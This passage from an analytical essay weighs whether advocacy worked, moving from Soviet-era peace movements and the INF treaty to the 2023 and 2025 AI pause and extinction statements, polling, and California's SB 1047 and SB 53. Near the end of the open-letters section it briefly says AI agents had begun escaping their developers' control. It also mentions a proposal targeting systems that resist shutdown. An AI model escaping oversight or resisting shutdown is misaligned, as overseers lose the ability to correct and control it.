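Soviet leaders also paid for some of the protest. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and Peace Propaganda*, an index of Soviet party documents, lists aid to the World Peace Council, an international body that Moscow controlled, and an April 1980 decision on further activities against the new missiles. The CIA put Soviet funding of the council at $63 million in 1980. The West German government said that East Germany was secretly giving the West German Communist Party more than $2 million a month. In 1981 Denmark expelled a KGB officer, Vladimir Merkulov, partly for using a Danish journalist to manipulate and fund the country's peace movement. In 1982 a forged letter, supposedly from the American secretary of state, circulated in Belgium and Luxembourg and distorted NATO's nuclear strategy.

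The CIA's analysts found it hard to judge what Soviet support for the peace movement achieved. They thought covert support had let the movement grow larger than its own resources would have allowed, but that strong antinuclear movements existed without Soviet help in every country due to receive the missiles except Italy. They also thought Moscow had very little influence over Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Some groups were moving away from Moscow. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council was calling more strongly for both sides to disarm, and in June 1982 the West German Greens broke with the Communists, partly over Soviet actions in Poland and Afghanistan. Historians still argue about how far Moscow steered the protests. Nehring and Ziemann (2012), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, criticise accounts that trace the protests to the Soviet Union.

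Reagan made a similar charge about the American freeze campaign. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating the freeze's sincere supporters. When asked for evidence at a press conference in November, he said there was "plenty". The Christian Science Monitor reprinted his answer in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. In January 1983 his national security adviser, William Clark, sent him a memo with quotations from an FBI official that Clark thought proved Reagan right. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) folder.

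The official, Edward O'Malley, had told a House committee in July 1982 that the KGB had secretly passed money to the American Communist Party. Party members held the key positions in the US Peace Council, the World Peace Council's American branch, and both councils had helped plan the New York rally that June. KGB officers had asked their contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings and hand out leaflets. But O'Malley added that he did not attribute the rally's large turnout to any of these groups, and Clark's memo included that sentence.

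The FBI's fuller report, released in March 1983, concluded that the Soviet Union had not achieved "a dominant role" in the freeze movement and did not "directly control or manipulate" it, according to an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily (1983). But the FBI also found that Moscow had stepped up its efforts over the previous two years, and repeated that the US Peace Council had been important in organising the New York rally.

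These findings support only a small part of Reagan's charge. Soviet-backed activists helped to organise one very large event, but the freeze would almost certainly have had nearly the same support without them. Vermont's town meetings, for example, voted for a freeze, and leaflets handed out by KGB contacts do not explain those votes.

Soviet involvement may still have hurt the movements. The Wilson Center's *Whither Pax Atomica?* argues that it helped Western governments dismiss peace groups as Soviet propaganda. The damage in the United States looks limited, since the freeze kept its support in the polls.

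A more serious problem for the movements was that the Soviet government allowed no comparable pressure on itself. In June 1982 eleven people in Moscow, led by the young artist Sergei Batovrin, founded the Group for Establishing Trust to campaign for peace independently of the state. Its bulletins, which Batovrin published from New York, reported the harassment and imprisonment of activists. The European campaigners had asked for the removal of the SS-20s as well as the American missiles, but they could increase political pressure only against the American ones.

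### The walkout

More than a million people protested across West Germany in the autumn of 1983, according to *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues). On 22 November the West German parliament approved the missile deployment anyway, and the first missiles arrived the next day. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in Geneva, which did not resume until March 1985.

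The walkout counts against the theory that Moscow wouldn't bargain because it hoped the protesters would win. If so, Soviet leaders should have been more willing to make a deal once that hope was gone. The CIA had judged that they would probably keep negotiating, partly because Western opinion might blame them if the talks collapsed. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington at the time, later blamed Reagan, whose belligerence he thought had hardened Moscow's position. Andropov was also seriously ill, and the Soviet Union did not have a vigorous leader until Gorbachev took over in March 1985.

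The protests may have contributed to the walkout in another way. Soviet officials had spent a year warning Europeans what would happen if the missiles came, and continuing to negotiate would have shown that some of the warnings were empty. But the direct cause was the arrival of the missiles, which the protesters had tried to prevent.

### What Gorbachev inherited

At the Politburo meeting of May 1983, Gorbachev backed Andropov's plans and told his colleagues, "We have to act." Four years later he signed a treaty that went far beyond anything the others had suggested that day.

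Part of the shift began before the protests. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces it to studies that a General Staff think-tank did in 1968 and 1972. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield. The studies found that the troops could not manage even 50, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. The planners kept this to themselves, because party doctrine required them to predict victory.

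In 1985 a small General Staff group under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev secretly drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages. The first would halve long-range arsenals and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, and the last would begin in 1995. The drafters wanted a strong negotiating position and good propaganda. They thought Washington would almost certainly refuse, much as the Americans who devised the zero option had expected Moscow to refuse. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously and announced it in January 1986.

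The peace movements cannot have caused the early studies, and there is no sign they suggested the plan. But they may have made the plan harder for Washington to ignore. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". George Shultz, the secretary of state, told his arms control officials that abolishing nuclear weapons was "a political hot button". Neither man mentioned the freeze campaign, but it had done a lot to make nuclear weapons a political issue in the United States.

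### Separating the missiles from SDI

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Europe only as part of a package that included limits on SDI. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo decided to negotiate on INF separately. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes this decision as the first of several large Soviet moves to meet American demands.

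The best single piece of Soviet evidence for the peace movements' influence is in the notes from that meeting, which the National Security Archive has published in translation. Gorbachev told his colleagues that untying the package, along with an offer to cut 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles, was the biggest step they could take to "make an impression on the outside world" and on public opinion. He feared that if he merely rebuked the Americans, Reagan would pretend to want an agreement, blame Moscow for the lack of one and gain time to develop SDI.

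However, Soviet leaders talked about public opinion all the time, so the remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a researcher starts with a 0.3 probability that the movements mattered to this decision, and thinks Gorbachev would have made such a remark with probability 0.9 if they did and 0.6 if they did not. Reading the notes should raise her estimate only to about 0.39. Gorbachev may also have chosen his words to persuade the Politburo, since a concession to Washington would be easier to justify as a way of putting pressure on Reagan.

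In 1983 Andropov wanted to turn Western opinion against Reagan while conceding as little as possible. By 1987 Gorbachev was willing to make a major concession to win it over.

A memo that Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him the day before the meeting points to a different motive. Savranskaya and Blanton think it persuaded him. Gorbachev's main goal was a treaty to halve long-range weapons. Yakovlev argued that the Republican right was strong and a presidential election was coming, so Gorbachev had to sign an INF treaty as soon as possible if he wanted the long-range treaty while Reagan was still in office. By Savranskaya and Blanton's account, the argument was mainly about American politics, so peace campaigners could have influenced it only indirectly, through anything they had done to make Reagan want an agreement.

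### Scientists and other go-betweens

Before he could separate the two issues, Gorbachev had to become less afraid of SDI. He told the Politburo to "stop being afraid" of it in March 1986 but took almost another year to do so himself. Savranskaya and Blanton partly credit two Soviet scientists, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who did not believe that SDI would work. Early in 1987 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that arms control should move ahead quickly, even if that meant a separate INF deal. He also privately discussed untying the package with two American scientists. Frances FitzGerald gives Sakharov's speech much of the credit for the decision, but Savranskaya and Blanton think the internal documents point to other people.

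Scientists and other experts from the two blocs had been meeting for years, with the party's permission. The Bukovsky Archive's index shows that in 1980 and 1981 the Central Committee's Secretariat dealt with the Soviet dues for Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons. It also approved preparations for a joint conference with American doctors against nuclear war, and let Georgy Arbatov, the leading Soviet expert on the United States, join the Palme Commission, an independent international group on disarmament. The same Secretariat was running the campaign against NATO's missiles, so it probably approved these contacts partly for their propaganda value, but the Soviet participants could also bring ideas home.

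Randall Forsberg, who wrote the freeze campaign's founding appeal, worked with European colleagues on non-offensive defence, the idea that armies should be able to defend their own territory but not invade anyone else's. In *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (2026) says that such ideas caught on in the Soviet Union under Gorbachev and contributed much to the demilitarisation of Europe. If he is right, this is the most direct route from the freeze campaign to Soviet policy, though it runs through experts instead of crowds and concerns tanks and troops more than nuclear missiles.

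An unlikely competing explanation for the same change is a conversation Gorbachev had with Margaret Thatcher in March 1987. She told him that the Soviet forces in Europe frightened people who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, this moved him, and he often brought it up when the Politburo discussed military doctrine. *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987* (Chernyaev, 1987) records him doing so again as the Politburo debated whether to admit that the Soviet side had more troops in central Europe than NATO. Someone at the session warned that keeping up the lie would make matters worse with public opinion. The opinion that worried Gorbachev therefore included fear of the Soviet Union, which he had heard about from a prime minister who had fought her own country's peace movement.

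### The economy and the missiles

Economic decline is the most common rival explanation. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg 2014) reviews a dispute about when Soviet leaders recognized it. William Wohlforth and his co-authors argue that the leaders grasped how badly the economy was falling behind only in the early 1980s, and that this led to Gorbachev's policies. Mark Kramer replies that the Politburo was already worried in 1980, yet none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered his reforms. Trachtenberg thinks the leaders had known about the problem since the late 1960s and that it had moderated Soviet policy long before Gorbachev. His main example is December 1981, when Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops into Poland even if the opposition took control.

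Any Soviet leader had an economic reason to want a cheaper foreign policy. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that reviving the country required freeing it from the arms race. Andropov was worried about the economy too. He ended the May 1983 meeting by lecturing his ministers about food, transport and the harvest, but six months later his negotiators walked out. Economic trouble can explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but not why Andropov's government refused one.

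The argument that American military pressure helped, because the new missiles gave Washington something to trade, is fairly strong for the INF treaty. Gorbachev described the Pershing II missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple", and his supporters in the Soviet military backed the treaty because it removed them. SDI fits this explanation less well, because Gorbachev's fear of it had already faded when he stopped insisting on limits to it as a condition for the treaty.

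Gorbachev also gave up far more missiles than the United States did. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. The Soviet total included 239 of the new Oka missiles, which the Soviet military had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range of 500. Shultz warned that the United States would deploy similar missiles if the Oka stayed, and Gorbachev agreed to give it up in April 1987 while Akhromeyev was out of the room. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences to central Moscow. Military pressure helped persuade Gorbachev to negotiate, but concessions on this scale also depended on what he believed, so Freeman may be right that abolitionists mattered too.

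### One movement at two dates

Soviet policy was least flexible when the Western protests were largest, and Gorbachev made his big concessions after the crowds had shrunk. The main change between 1983 and 1987 was in the Soviet leadership, so comparing protest and Soviet concessions year by year could easily make protest look harmful even if it wasn't. Western public opinion gave Andropov a reason to wait, because he saw it as a weapon against Reagan, but it gave Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement anyway, a reason to offer more.

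A movement's effect on a rival government therefore depends on what that government wants, and it can change when the leader changes. An evaluator in December 1983 could fairly have called the European protests a partial backfire, since they had probably encouraged Moscow to hold out and had not kept out any missiles. An evaluator in December 1987 would also have had to count the treaty signed that month, which was based on an offer that Washington had made partly because of the protests.

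Evaluators can sometimes learn what a rival government is thinking before its archives open. By February 1983, CIA analysts had worked out that Moscow expected the missiles to arrive despite the protests. They could not have known that Gorbachev would be in charge two years later.

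## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 on pausing AI

The freeze campaigners wanted two governments to stop an arms race together, because neither would stop alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking a handful of AI companies for a similar joint pause. The letter and two later statements are the best-known acts of AI safety advocacy, and people who agree about the danger still disagree about whether they helped. The private papers of the officials and executives involved are not yet public, so the evidence comes mostly from polls, the order of public events and one set of experiments.

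### What the signers asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful model on the market, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The signers also wanted seven longer-term reforms, including new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made material, and liability for harm.

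More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March. The total eventually reached 31,810. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had drafted the text with advice from experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the letter leaked early and that pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

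In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The March signers had asked these companies, among others, to pause, but the May statement contained no specific request.

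The Future of Life Institute made a firmer demand on 22 October 2025 in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be built safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it. Early signers included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). By 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signatures, including some from a parallel petition.

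### What the public thinks of a pause

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support one. Of these, 69% were in favour and 13% against. When YouGov repeated the question later that month, support was 61% with the same wording, 60% when it added the case against a pause, and 58% when it gave no context. Support therefore differed by at most three points between wordings in the later poll, but by eight points between the two polls when the wording was identical.

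Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried a more neutral version that April, telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

Pollsters seem not to have asked about a pause before the letter proposed one, so nobody can compare support before and after. The nearest substitute is a question about whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In January 2023 Monmouth University found 55% in favour and 41% against, and in April Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against.

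That looks like a gain of 15 points, but the same two pollsters got very different answers on whether AI would do more good than harm. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities had offered more possible answers. Differences this large probably come from how the polls were designed. GPT-4 was also released between the two polls, so even a real gain could not be credited to the letter alone.

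More recent polls cover different kinds of pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a 2025 survey about systems that can outperform humans at most tasks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its October statement. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey in which likely voters chose between pairs of policies. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported on a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

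| Poll | Date | Proposal | In favour | Against, or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Pause on some AI research, more neutral wording | 51% | 25% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | not given |
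| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The two rows from June 2026 are the best evidence of current support for a pause. Voters preferred a temporary ban to doing nothing by more than three to one, and preferred safety standards to the same ban by a similar margin. Roughly two in five seem to want a ban only if the alternative is no rules. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in September 2026, Americans similarly wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Advocates who cite two-thirds support for a pause are quoting real numbers, but most of those supporters would probably accept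 weaker measures.

Advocates also sometimes overstate the figures. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said in October 2025 that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He based this on the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development, but people who reject that option do not necessarily reject superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 64% supported holding it back.

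Polls on the pace of AI show little trend over three years. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down in August 2023, and 66% of Americans said in March 2026 that it needed to slow down. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for May, and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives 64% for late September. The questions differ too much to establish a decline, but the results do count against the idea that the letters turned the public off. Support was wide within days of the first letter and lasted through three years of ridicule from opponents, much as support for the freeze lasted through the White House campaign against it.

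The letters did less to make AI risk salient to the public, at least at first. A campaigner replying to *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay by an advocate, recalls that almost all media reported on both 2023 texts. Yet about a month after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. People agreed with the letter when pollsters asked about it, but otherwise seldom thought about it.

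### Washington and London

The extinction statement clearly influenced what politicians said. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic article on risk assessment, notes that the question of extinction had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November.

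The timing of the summit fits the idea that the statement helped. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement came out. But on 24 May he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and Downing Street said they had discussed existential threats. All three signed the statement the following week. Sunak may have acted because hundreds of scientists had signed a public warning, or because the three executives had already persuaded him in person. No public document shows which. The statement probably made it easier for him to explain the summit to voters.

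American officials had started work on AI policy before the first open letter. The White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the government's standards agency released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of the leading AI companies on 4 May 2023, and in July seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

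Parts of Biden's order resemble the pause letter. The order required officials to collect reports on large computing clusters and draw up guidance on watermarking, and the March signers had asked for both. This resemblance is only a hoop test in process tracing, meaning that it is consistent with the letter having influenced the order but doesn't establish that it did. Policy researchers had been circulating such ideas before the letter. Biden also had other reasons to worry about AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

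ChatGPT is the most obvious common cause of the 2023 texts and the government action that followed, since it got both ministers and letter-writers interested in AI within the same few months. The United States would very likely have issued some kind of executive order without either text. The advocates may have changed how much attention the order and the summit gave to catastrophic risk, as opposed to fraud, bias or jobs. No government seriously considered the moratorium that the March signers had asked for. Any gains in the United States were also short-lived, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

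Within days, the Future of Life Institute claimed that the letter had influence. In its FAQ, the institute said that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments to act faster on UNESCO's AI ethics principles. The FAQ also mentions a request to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. UNESCO's member states had adopted the principles in 2021, so the letter could at most have sped up action on them, and the commission did not stop the releases.

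The October 2025 statement may have influenced the Sanders and Casar proposal, which would ban systems that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. But Sanders has defended the proposal mainly by citing warnings from people who work at AI companies, and he has said nothing publicly that shows the statement led him to it.

### What the companies did next

No laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had made no comment when Fortune first reported on the letter. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI was therefore doing something close to what the signers wanted, but apparently for its own reasons, so we can't credit the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival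 to GPT-4.

The signers had foreseen part of the difficulty. The institute's FAQ says that the companies would like a pause but feel competitive pressure to keep going, and that a joint promise would relieve it. But any company that stopped alone would lose ground to the others, and nobody had the authority to make them all promise at once, whereas the freeze at least had two governments that could negotiate with each other.

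Musk was the most awkward signer. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it publicly in July. The letter therefore did not push him into the race, but the timing supports the charge that he had a commercial interest in a pause by the companies ahead of him. He had also warned about AI for years and may have meant what he signed. His signature brought the letter attention but also made it easier to dismiss as a competitor's manoeuvre.

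### Did the warnings advertise the technology?

Critics have long objected that warning people AI might end humanity is good publicity for the companies that make it. Some advocates partly agree. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* argues that, to attract investment, AI laboratories exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI, and that people who fear AI are unusually likely to believe them.

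The letters could have fed the race in this way only if they made AI look more powerful and so attracted money or rivals that would otherwise have stayed away. There is some evidence for the first step. In experiments run in 2024, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people who read headlines about AI catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

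The second step has much less support. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google had been hurrying to answer ChatGPT since the previous December. The people who signed the March letter were already complaining about an "out-of-control race". Investors could also try ChatGPT themselves, and they probably learned more from that than they could from an open letter. The warnings may have attracted some extra money, but it would be hard to distinguish from investment that was already planned or under way.

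The company heads signed a sentence about how powerful AI might become but not a request that they stop building it, which critics see as evidence of marketing. Executives looking for free publicity would do that, but so would executives who believed the warning and did not trust their rivals to stop. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to advertise then, so pure marketing is a poor explanation in his case.

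The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by saying that AI companies had already declared human-level AI their goal, so advocates were not inventing it. It added that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them, and that malicious users could already do harm with them.

### Credibility and the letters' opponents

Critics also accuse the signers of crying wolf. According to The Deep View's *Poll*, written about a year after the letter, the pause never happened and nobody stumbled upon superintelligence. The newsletter also describes a mild counter-mobilization, in which the letter prompted the technology industry to argue that a pause would be dangerous, partly because other countries would not have to observe it.

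The March 2023 signers asked for time to write safety rules before the next generation of models. They did not predict disaster within six months, so the absence of one is weak evidence against them. Because the letter called for a pause, people could still easily remember it as a failed forecast.

The strongest testimony that the letter backfired comes from someone sympathetic to its cause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the other two statements, says he was wrong to welcome the pause letter at first. He argues that it weakened the extinction statement two months later. He adds that opponents have since used it as "a club" against anyone who worries about advanced AI, claiming that they all wanted a pause in 2023, when most did not.

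His account deserves weight because it goes against his own cause and earlier opinion. But he is describing arguments among people who follow AI policy closely, and he does not show that any official or legislator changed position because of the letter. Without a pause letter to quote, opponents would probably have quoted something else. The letter also did not stop Altman, Amodei and Hassabis from later signing the extinction statement. It seems to have harmed the advocates' reputation among some insiders, but nobody has measured by how much.

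The October 2025 statement drew similar criticism. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it counterproductive. He argued that only a global body with nearly unchecked power could enforce the ban, and that such a body would be worse than the danger. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

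Supporters replied that a statement of principle can come before a plan. Tegmark compared it to the call to ban child labour, which reformers rightly made before anyone had settled the legal definitions. Ball then said that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built, but that the phrase about waiting until it was safe worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who saw the phrase as a compromise meant for people like Ball. The drafters had provoked an opponent by softening their demand, which is a good reason to test wording on critics as well as supporters.

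*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of control over AI as a worry that has moved from science fiction to a pressing concern, and notes that company leaders are themselves asking for a slowdown. This change makes the signers' early warnings look more credible, but it does not show that the warnings caused it. It came more than three years after the pause letter, and after AI agents had begun to escape their developers' control.

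### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing damage. They and other critics feared that a speculative catastrophe would draw attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs. The signers of the pause letter had listed propaganda and job losses among their worries, and the Future of Life Institute said the two sets of concerns were compatible and it had supported rules on both.

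Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this fear in three experiments on 10,800 people, with preregistered hypotheses. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper's style, so that the three sets would differ only in subject.

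Participants then rated AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who read about catastrophe should have rated these harms lower than participants who read nothing.

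In most comparisons, people who had read about catastrophe did not rate immediate harms lower. In the first study they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points out of five. The exception was the second study, where they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three studies, that result narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. In the larger third study, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference easily explained by chance. Judging from that study's P value, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

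The participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. All groups in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Reading five headlines about extinction did not change that ranking. Advocates can cite this against the charge that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms, but it also means the warnings did little to make catastrophe people's main concern.

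The Zurich experiments did not measure effects on institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministries have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that the results leave open whether talk of catastrophe shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

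The two main government actions of 2023 give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction drew attention away from AI's existing harms. Biden's executive order covered civil rights, workers and consumer fraud as well as the most powerful models, so officials in Washington seem to have added the new concern to the old ones. The British summit concentrated on the most advanced systems. Just before it, more than a hundred organisations and experts, including Britain's main trade union federation, complained in an open letter to Sunak that he had shut out the people AI was already affecting. Their complaint is evidence that extinction talk narrowed the summit's agenda, though a summit on every harm from AI might have achieved little on any of them. The guests included the company heads Sunak had met in May, who had their own reasons to prefer discussing future models to discussing the products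 they were already selling.

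## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

A bill leaves a better record than an open letter because legislators publish successive drafts, committees list supporters and opponents, and a California governor who vetoes a bill explains why in writing. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener.

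### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Legislators wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before releasing it, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could help cause a critical harm. Releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm would have been illegal. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

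If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive group Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes the fight from the supporters' side, using anonymous sources. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, and Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted its suggestions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Democratic congresswoman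 Nancy Pelosi. The AI companies' opposition is evidence against the common claim among critics that the big AI companies were behind the bill.

Wiener mainly argued that companies admitted the risks were real, but nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. Opponents said the bill would stifle innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, in which developers publish models for anyone to download and modify. The final text answers that objection because it required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But it also required them to take reasonable care that some copies modified by other people did not pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to promise for a model anyone can download.

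SB 1047's opponents had wealthier backers. Ron Conway, an investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall in 2021. Among its supporters, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. A poll that supporters and opponents worded together found that the public favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

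### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's dangers.

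His first objection fits badly with his later signing of SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, the stated reasons were a cover and Newsom was repaying allies such as Conway, but that is a guess about motive from the losing side. Newsom may also have thought that a crude threshold was good enough for deciding who must publish documents, but not who could face heavy penalties.

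### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to advise him on AI rules. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended more transparency from companies, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents. It also found that evidence of danger had grown since the veto, citing an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

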